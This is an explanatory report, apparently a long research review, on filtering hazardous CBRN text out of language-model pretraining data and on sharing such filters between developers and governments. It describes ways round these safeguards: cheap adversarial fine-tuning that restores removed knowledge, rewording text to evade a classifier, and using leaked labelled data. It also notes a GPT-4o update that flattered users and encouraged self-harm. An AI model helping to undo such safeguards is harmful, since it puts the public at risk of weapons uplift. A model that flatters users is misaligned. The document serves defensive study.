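# Sharing pretraining hazard filters between AI developers and governments

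## What is a pretraining hazard filter, and which parts of it could be shared?

A pretraining hazard filter is a set of rules and small AI models that finds dangerous technical text and removes it from the data a larger AI model learns from. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, learn most of what they know in pretraining. In this first and longest stage of training, a model learns to predict the next piece of text across hundreds of millions of documents. A small number of those documents could help someone make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon, and the hope is that a model trained without them will know less about how to make one.

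Building a good filter requires examples of weapons-relevant text, experts to label them and a secure place to keep them, and few developers have all three. Several of the largest say that they filter their pretraining data, but *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that none had given precise details of what they removed, how, or how much. One response would be a pool in which developers and government institutes share labelled examples and finished filters through a custodian, an organisation that holds the material and decides who may use it. As of December 2026, nobody has publicly described such a pool in operation, but there are a few published research filters, some datasets that require registration, and a number of proposals.

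### One document's path through a filter

O'Brien and colleagues documented their own filter in unusual detail. EleutherAI, a research group that releases open models, worked on the project with the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies and tests advanced AI. The filter targeted "proxy" knowledge rather than real weapons recipes. Proxy knowledge is published biology that is closely related to weapons work but not dangerous in itself, and the project used a public benchmark called WMDP to define it.

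Consider how a real filter would handle a hypothetical web article on how an influenza virus assembles inside a cell. The filter first checks the article against a blocklist, a list of words and phrases used to flag documents for closer checking or removal. The team made theirs by having a language model extract specialist terms from 15,231 expert-labelled papers, then keeping only the terms that appeared often enough in the hazardous papers relative to ordinary biology. That left 6,178 terms. Looking them up is simple string matching and takes almost no compute. About 92% of the 410 million documents in the main pretraining set contained too few of the terms to need further checking. The influenza article contains "viral assembly" and "interferon response", both on the list, and two matches are enough to send it for further checking.

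The next stage is the classifier, a small model that scores how likely a document is to be hazardous, on a scale from 0 to 1. The team trained it on 198,184 documents already marked as hazardous or harmless. It scores a long document in chunks, and the filter removes the whole document if any chunk scores above a set threshold. Suppose the highest-scoring chunk of the influenza article scores 0.03. One version of the filter has a threshold of 0.0105 and would remove the article, while a laxer version has a threshold of 0.5 and would keep it.

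Other teams filter differently. At the AI company Anthropic, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, had a classifier score every document without using a blocklist first, and chose a threshold of 0.939. That threshold can't be compared with 0.0105 because the two classifiers score on different scales. A threshold is meaningful only with the classifier it was tuned for, so companies would need to share the two together. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, instead removed a fixed share of the text, taking out the highest-scoring documents until a fifth of it was gone. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed only individual tokens (words or fragments of words) from documents. They point out that "virus" may refer to virology or computer security, and only the surrounding words can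 show which. A blocklist doesn't take those words into account, which is why a classifier follows it.

People often confuse this kind of filter with two safeguards that come later. In refusal training, a developer takes a model that has finished pretraining and trains it further to decline dangerous requests. This changes how the model responds, but the knowledge stays in the model. Input and output filters come later still, checking what users type and what the model answers while it is in use. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body through which six large developers share safety information. Its *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) puts the three safeguards in separate categories: limiting what a model can do, shaping how it behaves, and detecting misuse.

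The difference matters most for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Whoever downloads one can leave out the input and output filters and undo the refusals with adversarial fine-tuning, which is further training by an outsider to restore a capability that the developer removed or suppressed. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* blog post argues for filtering pretraining data because a model that lacks the knowledge to make a bomb is unlikely to help with one, even if it never refuses. However, a user can still paste the missing information into the prompt, and the Frontier Model Forum warns that a model may also develop a dangerous capability by combining information from documents that are individually harmless.

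### How a filter goes wrong

A filter can miss hazardous documents or remove harmless ones. Recall is the share of hazardous documents that it catches, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless documents that it removes.

Suppose a corpus has 100 million documents, of which 0.1%, or 100,000, are hazardous. These numbers and the error rates below are invented. A filter with 95% recall removes 95,000 of the hazardous documents and misses 5,000. If its false-positive rate is 1%, it also removes 999,000 of the 99.9 million harmless documents. Only about 9% of the documents it removes are hazardous, even though the classifier is good, because hazardous documents are so rare in the corpus.

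Moving the threshold trades one mistake for the other. The table shows the same invented corpus under three settings.

| Threshold | Recall | False-positive rate | Hazardous documents missed | Harmless documents removed | Hazardous share of removals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 80% | 0.1% | 20,000 | 99,900 | 44% |
| Middle | 95% | 1% | 5,000 | 999,000 | 9% |
| Low | 99% | 5% | 1,000 | 4,995,000 | 2% |

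Moving from the middle threshold to the low one catches 4,000 more hazardous documents but also removes about four million more harmless ones, roughly a thousand for each hazardous document caught. Whether that trade-off makes sense depends on how much harm a missed document could do and how useful the harmless ones were. Chen and colleagues found that an overly aggressive filter did most of its damage to ordinary chemistry and biology. That loss would matter much more to a company building a laboratory assistant than to one building a coding tool, so the two might sensibly run the same classifier at different thresholds.

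When O'Brien and colleagues lowered their filter's threshold from 0.5 to 0.0105, the share of documents removed from the final stage of pretraining rose from about 2% to about 5%. On the broader of their two test sets, the blocklist caught 98% of the hazardous documents, and 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. But more than a third of the documents in their labelled collection were hazardous. Such documents are rare in raw web text, so a much smaller share of the documents flagged there would be hazardous. A developer that borrows a filter therefore has to measure its errors again on its own data.

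### The parts that could change hands

An information hazard is a risk that arises from spreading true information, even if that information is not secret. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists such hazards, along with national security law and weapons treaties, among the reasons researchers often study harmless stand-ins instead of the real thing. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a study of how far language models help beginners, uses a narrower term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, "attention hazard", for the harm that can come from just pointing at something. Much of what a filter contains is this kind of hazard, because it would reveal which public documents matter.

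The parts of a filter differ widely in how much they would help someone find hazardous information. They appear below in rough order from least to most sensitive. The order is a judgement, because nobody has measured what a leak of each part would do.

The least sensitive part to share is a written definition of what counts as hazardous. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026), from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, sorts biology into three tiers: a very narrow top tier, which it recommends removing from pretraining data; a middle tier of research with notable potential for misuse, reserved for verified scientists; and a broad remainder that models should always discuss. A developer that adopts such a scheme gets expert judgement about where to draw the lines but still has to build the whole filter. A leak would do little harm, because a definition at this level names topics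 without giving methods, and some of it follows public government lists of controlled pathogens. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) argues for a similar common scheme for biological datasets, where developers now make these decisions alone.

Definitions alone are of limited use, though. *The Biosecurity Blind Spot* (Sharma, Singh and colleagues, 2026) had a language model score 1,000 biology preprints three times against 17 written criteria. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement between runs and 0.67 is the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions, nine criteria fell below the minimum, including the one for synthesis routes, at 0.33. In Chen and colleagues' preliminary tests, a large model working from a written definition did best, but adding it to the real filter made the results worse. They suspect that harm is hard to specify in a prompt and easier to convey through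 labelled examples.

Test results could also be shared. They show a developer which filters work, and on which subjects, before it spends anything on building one, though it still needs a filter and has to run its own checks. An overall score reveals little to an attacker, but a breakdown by subject can reveal specific weaknesses. In *BioTIER*, for example, 398 of the 542 prompts test whether finished models refuse dangerous questions. Most of the 52 models answered every one of these prompts on one theme. Marshall and colleagues reported the gap but withheld the theme's name. The same caution would apply to a filter known to miss a certain kind of paper, since models trained on data it had screened would probably have learned from those papers.

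A blocklist lets the recipient make a first pass over an entire corpus with little compute. Used alone, it also removes a lot of harmless text. O'Brien and colleagues removed more than 8% of their pretraining documents that way, and the sample of terms they print includes "bioinformatics" and "inactivated vaccine". The recipient therefore still needs a classifier, unless it can accept losing a lot of data, and has to extend an English list to the other languages in its data. If a list of thousands of broad virology terms leaked, it would reveal little beyond the ordinary vocabulary of the field, but a short list of specific items that experts consider worrying, like the one Anthropic's team compiled, would show a stranger what to look for. Either kind would also show which words to avoid to get a text past the filter. Practice on publishing blocklists varies, and the WMDP team kept its own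 private.

A developer that has the classifier's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can start filtering at once. It can run the classifier on its own machines, without showing anyone its data or holding the dangerous examples used to train the classifier. It still has to choose a threshold, supply the computing power (in *Deep Ignorance*, under 1% of that used to train the main model) and have someone competent read a sample of the results.

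A classifier that finds hazardous documents in order to delete them will also find them for someone who wants to read them. Sharma and colleagues built a screening tool for a protective purpose, and their results show how quickly such a tool can narrow a search. Keywords cut 52,713 preprints to 2,361, and the language model then flagged 232 of the 1,000 most recent. Someone with the classifier's weights could also reword a text until its score fell below the threshold. Some filters would do more harm than others if they leaked. One method that Chen and colleagues tried detects harmful text by comparing an ordinary model with a "canary" model trained on harmful CBRN documents, and a leak of the canary would give others a model trained on that material.

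Labelled hazard data, the example documents that experts have marked as hazardous or harmless, is the most useful part and the most sensitive. A developer that has it can train a classifier to suit its own languages and budget, retrain it as the science advances, and measure the recall of someone else's filter. Developers can also use the data to make a subject harder to relearn, as Glarou and Jaggi did by training their models against some of the removed documents. The recipient still has to do the engineering, and it also has to guard the data.

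A filter is hard to build without labelled examples. Chen and colleagues had no labelled documents for testing their classifiers, so they had language models write some. They think the mismatch between those documents and real pretraining text may explain why their best scorer performed disappointingly in practice. A filter is most useful in cases that take expertise to judge, where a hazardous paper and a valuable one share a vocabulary and differ in a few details. It can learn that difference only from examples that contain the details, so harmless substitutes won't teach it to recognise hazardous papers. The labels are also sensitive, because they show any reader, including a malicious one, which papers an expert considers hazardous.

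A more direct problem is that the documents used to train a classifier to remove hazardous text can also be used to teach a model what the filter kept from it. *Deep Ignorance* used WMDP papers both to train its classifier and to fine-tune its filtered models when testing attacks on them. O'Brien and colleagues expect good attack data to be a key bottleneck for anyone trying to undo a filter, and note that the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make. A leak of a shared collection would give attackers such data for free and weaken every open-weight model that relied on the filter, including those already released. Nobody could recall the leaked documents, and Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) makes the same point about pathogen datasets on the open web.

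Researchers already restrict access to this kind of data, even when the material is mild. WMDP's hazard papers are proxies, but users must still register to download them. O'Brien and colleagues released their code and models but withheld the documents that their filter had removed. *BioDisclose* (2026), a test of biomedical safety, keeps its high-risk prompts out of public repositories and asks approved users not to share them. Data on real weapons work would need much stricter controls than registration.

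Hosted scoring lets a developer use a classifier without receiving its weights. The developer sends documents to whoever holds the classifier and gets scores back. This gives it most of the benefit of having the weights, and it still sets the threshold and removes the documents itself. A thief couldn't reconstruct the classifier's training examples directly from the scores, although a user with unlimited queries could rank public papers by score or train an imitation of the classifier. The main drawback is privacy, because the developer would be showing its training data to an outsider. EleutherAI observes that companies avoid revealing how they pretrain, partly for competitive reasons and partly for fear of copyright suits. The developer could limit the exposure by running a blocklist first and sending only the documents it flags. Based on the figures in *Deep Ignorance*, it would then send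 about 35 million documents instead of 410 million, though they would be the 35 million richest in biology.

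## How well does filtering work?

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists shared pretraining filters among its priorities for biological and chemical security. Published tests suggest that such filters work, within limits. A filter can keep a model from learning a broad subject for about 1% more computing, with little loss of other knowledge. In open-weight models, filtering withstands far more adversarial fine-tuning than safeguards added after pretraining. But an attacker who already has the right documents can probably undo its effect for less than $100, and a model with web search may be able to look up the missing information.

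### What filtered models no longer know

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed public test, and a revised version was published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. The researchers trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters and 550 billion tokens of text, and varied the filtering. One version used only the blocklist. Another used the blocklist for most of pretraining and added the classifier for the last 50 billion tokens, a stage richer in science. In that stage, the researchers replaced the documents they removed with others that the blocklist had flagged but the classifier had cleared, so the model still saw about as much science. The filtering took a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 chips, or 0.83% of the computing used to train a model.

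The biology questions in WMDP are multiple choice with four options, so guessing should score 25%, but O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46%. They therefore built two stricter tests. The first kept only the 868 questions that other models couldn't answer from the options alone. On this test the filtered models scored lower than the unfiltered model, as intended, but higher than models treated with circuit breaking, a method that trains a finished model to scramble its internal processing of hazardous text. The second test used 1,076 questions and measured the probability the model gave each answer separately, so it couldn't compare the options. Here the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering caused no visible loss in scores on 53 non-biology school and university subjects, or on tests of common sense and reading.

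Anthropic's experiment of August 2025 found a smaller effect. Chen and colleagues trained pairs of models with and without filtering and tested them on WMDP questions. Filtering lowered accuracy from 33.7% to 30.8%, a drop of 2.9 percentage points. The headline figure of a 33% reduction counts only accuracy above the 25% expected from guessing, which fell from 8.7 points to 5.8.

That calculation is fair, and the drop is well outside the reported margin of error of 0.4 points. But the unfiltered model knew little to begin with. Both models scored below the 46% that always picking the longest answer would score on the biology questions, so the experiment can't show how much filtering would lower the score of a model that would otherwise know the subject well. The more useful finding is that, at the chosen threshold, the team saw no significant drop in performance on prose, code, mathematics,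 general knowledge or ordinary chemistry and biology.

OpenAI tried milder filtering on a much larger model and found almost no effect. For gpt-oss, an open-weight model with about 120 billion parameters, it reused the CBRN filters from an earlier model and roughly halved several biology datasets. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI hadn't cut in this way. The two did about equally well on biology, and the paper concluded that filtering "did not lead to easy wins". This suggests that removing only part of the relevant data brings little benefit. It is weak evidence against more thorough filtering, because a model that sees half of a large literature can still learn most of what is in it, and the two models may have differed in other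 ways.

### Filtering single tokens

A document filter has to keep or discard a whole article, even when only two sentences of it are dangerous. In January 2026 Rathi and Radford tested removing individual tokens instead. Their models were too small to have real weapons skills, so they tried to remove medical knowledge as a stand-in while keeping knowledge of biology, a neighbouring subject. For the same loss of medical knowledge, token filtering caused a smaller loss of biology knowledge than document filtering did.

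They also trained models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and found that both kinds of filtering became more effective as models grew. They measured this by estimating how much computation an unfiltered model would need to match the filtered model at predicting medical text. For the largest model, this was less than a seven-thousandth of the full training run with token filtering and about a thirtieth with document filtering. The ratio of 7,000 overstates the loss of knowledge, because prediction improves slowly with more computation, so a moderate gap in skill corresponds to a huge gap in computation. Other tests also suggest that filtering removed medical knowledge. On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered models scored close to chance, and in free answers the token-filtered ones produced statements such as "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria".

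*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) found the same trend in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. As model size increased, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened on the removed material and stayed small on everything else. Neither study tested models as large as frontier models. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse if very capable models learn a subject from the few samples that the filter misses.

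The team labelled its data without human experts, which matters for anyone thinking of pooling labelled data. They took a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks down a language model's internal activity into thousands of separate features, and had another model describe each feature in words. About 600 of the features concerned medicine. They labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features, then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one, so that a phrase like "insert the catheter" was labelled as a whole. They used these labels to train a classifier small enough to run on the entire corpus.

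The same method probably could not entirely replace expert labels for weapons work. Rathi and Radford note that the small models that researchers can inspect may lack suitable features for harder subjects, and their labels came from models far more capable than the ones they were filtering for. When they flipped some of the classifier's decisions at random, even a small rise in the error rate made filtering much less effective. A stricter threshold could make up for a poor classifier, but it would remove more harmless text. Token classifiers also improved on the weak labels they were trained on, while document classifiers did not, so a shared pool of good labels would be most useful to developers who filter whole documents.

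Token filtering also made it easier to train models to refuse only the intended questions, which could matter to a company selling a chatbot. When the team trained its models to refuse medical questions, the token-filtered model refused them about twice as often as the unfiltered model and still answered ordinary requests. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

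### How long the ignorance lasts

O'Brien and colleagues tested the filter against adversarial fine-tuning by training their models on WMDP's biology papers for 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens. Earlier safeguards had typically failed within a few hundred steps. The team also tested direct manipulation of a model's internal activity, and the filtered models resisted tampering better than the alternatives in all but one comparison. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text, which a business might do for innocent reasons, did not weaken the filter's effect but quickly undid circuit breaking.

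AISI's October 2026 study of protein models, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, sounds much less reassuring. These models learn from amino-acid sequences instead of text, by filling in hidden positions, and biologists use them to predict the effects of mutations. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models in five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, and removed viral proteins from the data. The filtering worked, and worked better on larger models. From the smallest size to the largest, filtered models improved only 36% as much as unfiltered models at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, compared with 99% as much for other proteins.

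The team then fine-tuned the models on the sequences it had removed. Even at 3 billion parameters, the models regained their lost ability to predict viral sequences after 12 to 20 hours on a single H100 chip, which cost $47 to $79. Restoring their ability to predict mutations took less fine-tuning.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that a fine-tuning run as long as the one O'Brien and colleagues used costs about $50, and they treat one such run as enough to reverse the filter. The run would take about 13 exaFLOPs (13 billion billion operations), based on a common rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token. This is slightly less than the protein models needed.

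| | O'Brien and colleagues | Maiwald and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model | 6.9 billion parameters, text | 3 billion parameters, proteins |
| Attacker's data | WMDP's biology papers, open to registered users | Viral sequences from public databases |
| Computing for the attack | About 13 exaFLOPs (calculated here) | 14 to 24 exaFLOPs |
| Approximate cost | $50 | $47 to $79 |
| Conclusion | Far more durable than other safeguards | Not durable against a modest budget |

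Much of the disagreement is therefore about what filtering should be measured against. O'Brien and colleagues compared it with other safeguards, while Maiwald and colleagues compared it with what an attacker can afford. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run 100 steps of fine-tuning can run several thousand for little more money.

The real difference that remains is the attacker's access to data. Both teams gave their simulated attacker the material that the filter had targeted, so neither price includes finding it. This hardly matters for viral proteins, because public databases already sort the sequences by virus. It could matter a great deal for text about weapons, because somebody has to collect the documents and know which ones are right. The $50 is therefore a minimum for undoing a text filter, and the full cost depends on how hard the hazardous documents are to assemble.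 Nobody has measured that difficulty for real weapons material, and O'Brien and colleagues leave it to future work.

The breadth of the filter also matters. In the protein models, a narrow filter mostly affected the virus families it removed, and widening it 42-fold increased the effect on viral proteins by only about 1.6 times in a 650-million-parameter model. The model also recovered lost knowledge fastest for the viruses of most concern. At that size, it caught up on influenza A before the team's first measurement, with about $2 of computing at the study's rates. Catching up on the combined group of bacterial viruses and unclassified viruses took about $14.

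An average score can also hide a filter's failures. Filtering reduced the largest protein model's ability to predict mutations, but most of the loss was in retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, and the model's ability barely changed for influenza's family. A developer that borrows a filter based on one overall score could miss such a failure.

*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) describes an attack that takes even fewer resources. It targets Evo 2, a genome model whose developers excluded viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms from its training data. Without any fine-tuning, a simple statistical model using Evo 2's internal activity could predict the effects of mutations and the virulence of viruses about as well as it could using a model trained on unfiltered data. Evo 2 may have learned enough from related genomes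 in its training set to make this possible. In the protein study, by contrast, the models depended heavily on data from the virus family in question, which Maiwald and colleagues find encouraging for efforts to control access to such data.

It is harder to say how much the type of model matters on its own, because text and protein models have not been tested against the same attack at the same size. The evidence on scale is also mixed. Larger protein models needed more fine-tuning data to recover, both in total and relative to their pretraining, while Rathi and Radford's larger language models needed less relative to their pretraining. Today's frontier models are so much larger than any of these that the dollar figures can't be applied to them directly.

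Developers can also make removed knowledge harder to recover. Glarou and Jaggi combined filtering with suppression, in which the model trains against some of the removed text during pretraining. In a 113-million-parameter model, suppression made the subject harder to relearn through fine-tuning even without filtering, and combining the two gave a better balance between resistance to relearning and general ability. They too used medicine as a stand-in, in models of no more than about a billion parameters, so the result may not hold for weapons knowledge or for larger models.

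### When the model can look it up

A filtered model can still use hazardous information that someone finds elsewhere and puts in the prompt. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and asked each one with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models answered well when given the abstract. Adding circuit breaking prevented most of this, because it interferes with how a model handles the subject as well as with what it remembers. But no combination of defences stopped an attacker who first fine-tuned the model and then supplied the text.

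O'Brien and colleagues argue that the gap may not matter much in practice, because if a search tool can find the information, a person could have found it without the model. That seems right for a single fact but less convincing for a project that takes weeks of reading, where a model could save a novice a lot of time by finding the relevant papers and explaining how they fit together. Filtering protects best when the model works offline or the missing information is hard to find.

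### Is it worth the cost?

Some people at frontier companies have concluded that filtering isn't worthwhile, at least for their own models. In a public statement attributed to him, an Anthropic employee who works on preventing misuse agreed that filtering has one main advantage, which is that if a model lacks knowledge of a dangerous subject, nobody can get help with it by tricking the model or stealing its weights. But he reported that removing only text directly about chemical and biological weapons had relatively small effects. Broader filtering gave mixed results, and making it work would probably have meant removing so much biology and chemistry that the models became much less useful to scientists. He also expected filtering to matter less as models increasingly use search tools to find information. Anthropic preferred classifiers that check conversations while the model is in use,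 because it can update them when someone finds a way around them.

A *Deep Ignorance* researcher, speaking for himself, replied that the statement left out most of what a reader would need to judge it. It didn't describe the filter, which could have been anything from a simple blocklist to a multi-stage system. It didn't name the tests or give figures for how much dangerous knowledge fell compared with related harmless knowledge. It also didn't specify whether Anthropic had replaced the removed documents with harmless ones on related subjects, which had prevented most of the damage to ordinary biology knowledge in his own project. It was unclear whether the company had run the experiments at full scale or extrapolated from simpler ones.

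The reply is fair, and the statement alone is not enough to overturn published results. The statement still deserves weight, because it comes from a company that had already published a favourable experiment and was well placed to build on it. The statement's account of narrow filtering is also consistent with the modest drop that Chen and colleagues measured, and its point about search tools is consistent with the tests with abstracts in *Deep Ignorance*.

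The two sides also have different products in mind. A company that keeps its weights private can monitor every conversation, and a filter adds less if the company needs that monitoring anyway to stop a model from misusing what it finds online. The developer of an open-weight model can't do this, so even an imperfect filter may be its best available safeguard, and may be worth the loss of some biology knowledge. A developer could also offer the public a filtered model and offer registered scientists one with the missing material restored. Roland and colleagues propose a cheaper way to do this, by training a single model with removable modules for sensitive subjects. When only some of the sensitive data was labeled, their method removed the targeted knowledge far better than filtering did, so it would help with the shortage of labels that a pool is meant to fix.

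### Hazards that filter badly

The results so far concern filtering out knowledge, most of it in biology and medicine. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reviews results across other kinds of harm and finds that the effects of filtering last best when it removes an entire field of science or engineering. Filtering works poorly on general tendencies such as writing abusive text or going along with harmful requests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also notes that filtering looks more effective for broad domains of knowledge than for narrower behaviours.

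O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works better on precise technical facts than on rudeness because those facts appear in a small share of documents, which can be removed. Rudeness takes no special knowledge, and a model can piece it together from ordinary language. Some models trained on less toxic text became easier to push into bad behaviour, perhaps because they had seen too little toxic text to recognise it.

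Cyber attack is the hardest of the serious hazards to filter, because attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge. To fix a security flaw, a programmer has to understand how someone could exploit it, and much of the skill lies in reading and writing code, which nearly every AI developer wants a model to do well. Casper and colleagues list this as an open problem. Roland and colleagues removed cybersecurity as a subject from a model of 800 million parameters by withholding about 40 million tokens of research papers from its training. But that removes defensive knowledge along with offensive knowledge, and it leaves the model's general programming ability in place. A shared cyber filter would therefore need labels that separate attack from defence, often within a single document, and it isn't clear that experts could agree on them.

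Biology has a milder form of the same overlap. Vaccine and weapon production use some of the same laboratory methods, but a developer can leave out specialised virology and still have a model that most customers find useful. Researchers have done much less separate testing of filters for chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. Chen and colleagues report one combined CBRN score, and Roland and colleagues removed all of nuclear physics without testing anything specific to weapons. The case for a shared filter is strongest for biology, and developers would need new experiments before relying on one for the other three.

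## Why do smaller open-weight developers depend on tools built by others?

A company that runs an AI model on its own servers can correct mistakes after release. In April 2025, OpenAI reversed an update to GPT-4o after outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Casper and colleagues point out that OpenAI couldn't do this with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people download more than three million times a month. Anyone who has a copy can keep using it and pass it on.

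A closed developer can also check who its customers are, watch for misuse and cut off access. An open-weight developer loses these options once others have downloaded the model. Casper and colleagues report that outsiders have fine-tuned thousands of open text models to disable their safeguards, and that altered open image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. What an open-weight model learns before release matters more because the developer can't correct it in copies that others already have.

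Open models are also catching up with the leading closed ones. AISI had estimated that they were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The institute warned that open models' growing hacking skills create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

Open-weight developers therefore have the strongest reasons to filter. Whether a small developer can afford to filter depends mostly on whether someone else has already paid for the expensive parts.

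### What a filter costs

Running a filter takes little compute, even for a large model. The filter in *Deep Ignorance* took 2,880 chip-hours to screen about 550 billion tokens. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters, trained on 13.7 trillion distinct tokens. That is 25 times as much text, so the same filter would need about 72,000 chip-hours. Reflection used about ten million chip-hours, on newer chips, for pretraining and the main round of reinforcement learning that followed. By this rough estimate, filtering would have added less than 1%. Beam's data has a higher share of science, so more documents would have needed the classifier, but the added compute would still have been small.

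Labels cost much more, but EleutherAI, which built the best-documented public filter, didn't have to pay for most of its own. It used about 20,000 papers that the WMDP project had labelled as proxies for hazardous biology, along with about 60,000 general biology papers. WMDP's datasets and tests had cost over $200,000. O'Brien and colleagues explain that they added synthetic examples written by Llama 3.3, which Meta gives away, and developed the filters on chips donated by the cloud company CoreWeave.

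Test training runs are another large expense. To measure what a filter does, a developer has to train one model with it and one without. The list of 18 models that EleutherAI released implies four long pretraining runs and six shorter final stages, about 2.3 trillion tokens in all. At the computing prices in AISI's protein study, renting the chips for those runs would cost roughly $300,000 to $400,000. A developer that borrows a tested filter can do fewer of these runs. If it skips them altogether, it may not discover that a filter is bad until the end of a long training run, and may then have to start again, a risk that Casper and colleagues describe.

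The cost of secure storage and legal advice is harder to estimate from EleutherAI's experience, because its filter targeted proxy knowledge and the team could be fairly open about its data. A developer that held real weapons documents would need secure storage, staff with permission to read them, and lawyers to advise whether it could legally hold them. Most of these costs are the same whether a company trains one model or ten, so they are a bigger burden for small developers.

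A small developer could save money by using only the blocklist, which needs no specialised chips. The *Deep Ignorance* model trained this way averaged 29.9% on the two strict biology tests, about the same as the best-known two-stage version (30.4%) and below the unfiltered model (39.7%). But it lost 1.7 percentage points on MMLU, a broad exam of school and university subjects, while the two-stage version lost only 0.1. O'Brien and colleagues were surprised that removing about a tenth of the data did so little damage, and concluded that filtering too little is a more common problem than filtering too much.

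A crude filter may be good enough for a general-purpose chatbot. But the blocklist came from expert-labelled papers, so a developer that uses it still depends on those experts. The results also come from English text on biology used as a proxy for weapons material. A developer that wants to keep most of the biology in its training data, or to filter real weapons material accurately, would need better labels.

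### What developers have disclosed

OpenAI avoided most of these costs when it made gpt-oss. Goldman (2025), in *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons?*, quotes the company's statement that it filtered the pretraining data for harmful content by "reusing the CBRN pre-training filters from GPT-4o". OpenAI had already built the filters for a closed product, so sharing them internally with an open one cost it little more than the computing.

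The example shows that a developer can reuse one model's filter for another, but not that the filter worked well the second time, since OpenAI's own comparison found almost no effect on biology skills. OpenAI also avoided the hardest parts of sharing between organisations, because the filters never left the company and it didn't have to trust an outsider with them. Other developers can download gpt-oss, but they still can't run OpenAI's filters on their own data.

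AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (October 2026) reported that Moonshot, a Chinese company, had removed a different kind of data, cyber-related material, from its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro while keeping general coding skills. According to Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), Moonshot had noticed that the model was getting better at exploiting software flaws although nobody had set out to teach it hacking. The company traced the skill to security material in its mid-training data, which a model sees after the main pretraining run, and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, and then removed both.

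To measure the effect, Moonshot compared the released model with a version trained without the removals. It gave each model the source code of real software, such as the Linux kernel, and a short hint, and asked it to break in. Within three attempts, the unfiltered version succeeded on 90.5% of the tasks and the released model on 81.0%. The removals doubled the failure rate, but the released model was still better at this than its predecessor, Kimi K3. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported that the weights were on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, by early November.

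Moonshot AI's work probably doesn't count as a pretraining hazard filter. The *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as a post-trained version of Kimi K3, so it presumably kept whatever K3 had learned about security in its main pretraining run. That may partly explain why the effect was modest. Another likely reason is that hacking overlaps with ordinary programming.

Reflection describes its data processing in great detail, but the steps it lists for web text and code are about quality, and none is aimed at weapons-relevant text. The team removed duplicates, machine-generated files, badly written pages and code with restrictive licences. The company also reports that Beam refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests, but that figure measures the finished model's behaviour and doesn't show what was in its training data.

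Meta took a similar approach in October 2026 with an open-weight model of 816 billion parameters. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), the company gave the model extra safety training after pretraining because its weights would be open. The announcement doesn't mention filtering the pretraining data, and refers readers to a separate model card for detailed safety results.

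| Open-weight model | Removal of hazardous data | What the developer has published about it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, gpt-oss (2025) | CBRN text, from pretraining data | Where the filters came from and a comparison with another model, but not how the filters work |
| EleutherAI, *Deep Ignorance* (2025) | Proxy biology text, from pretraining data | Method, amounts removed and effects |
| Meta, Muse Spark Open (2026) | Not mentioned in the announcement | The announcement covers only safety training after pretraining |
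| Moonshot, Kimi K3.1 Pro (2026) | Security data, from mid-training and reinforcement learning | Effect on one internal test |
| Reflection, Beam (2026) | No hazard filter among the steps for web text and code | Detailed account of quality filtering |

These five releases are a small sample, and they leave out widely used Chinese families such as Qwen, DeepSeek and GLM, as well as models built with public money. They also can't establish which developers filter, because companies tend to keep their pretraining methods secret and may remove hazardous text without announcing it. Stella Biderman, EleutherAI's executive director, told Goldman that OpenAI and Anthropic have the resources for this kind of filtering, "and who knows if they do it".

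This secrecy particularly affects small developers. Unless companies publish how much they filtered, a small developer can't tell whether gpt-oss showed little effect because filtering is a weak method or because OpenAI's filter was weak. It has to either learn from the few groups that publish their methods or pay for its own experiments.

### What EleutherAI gave away

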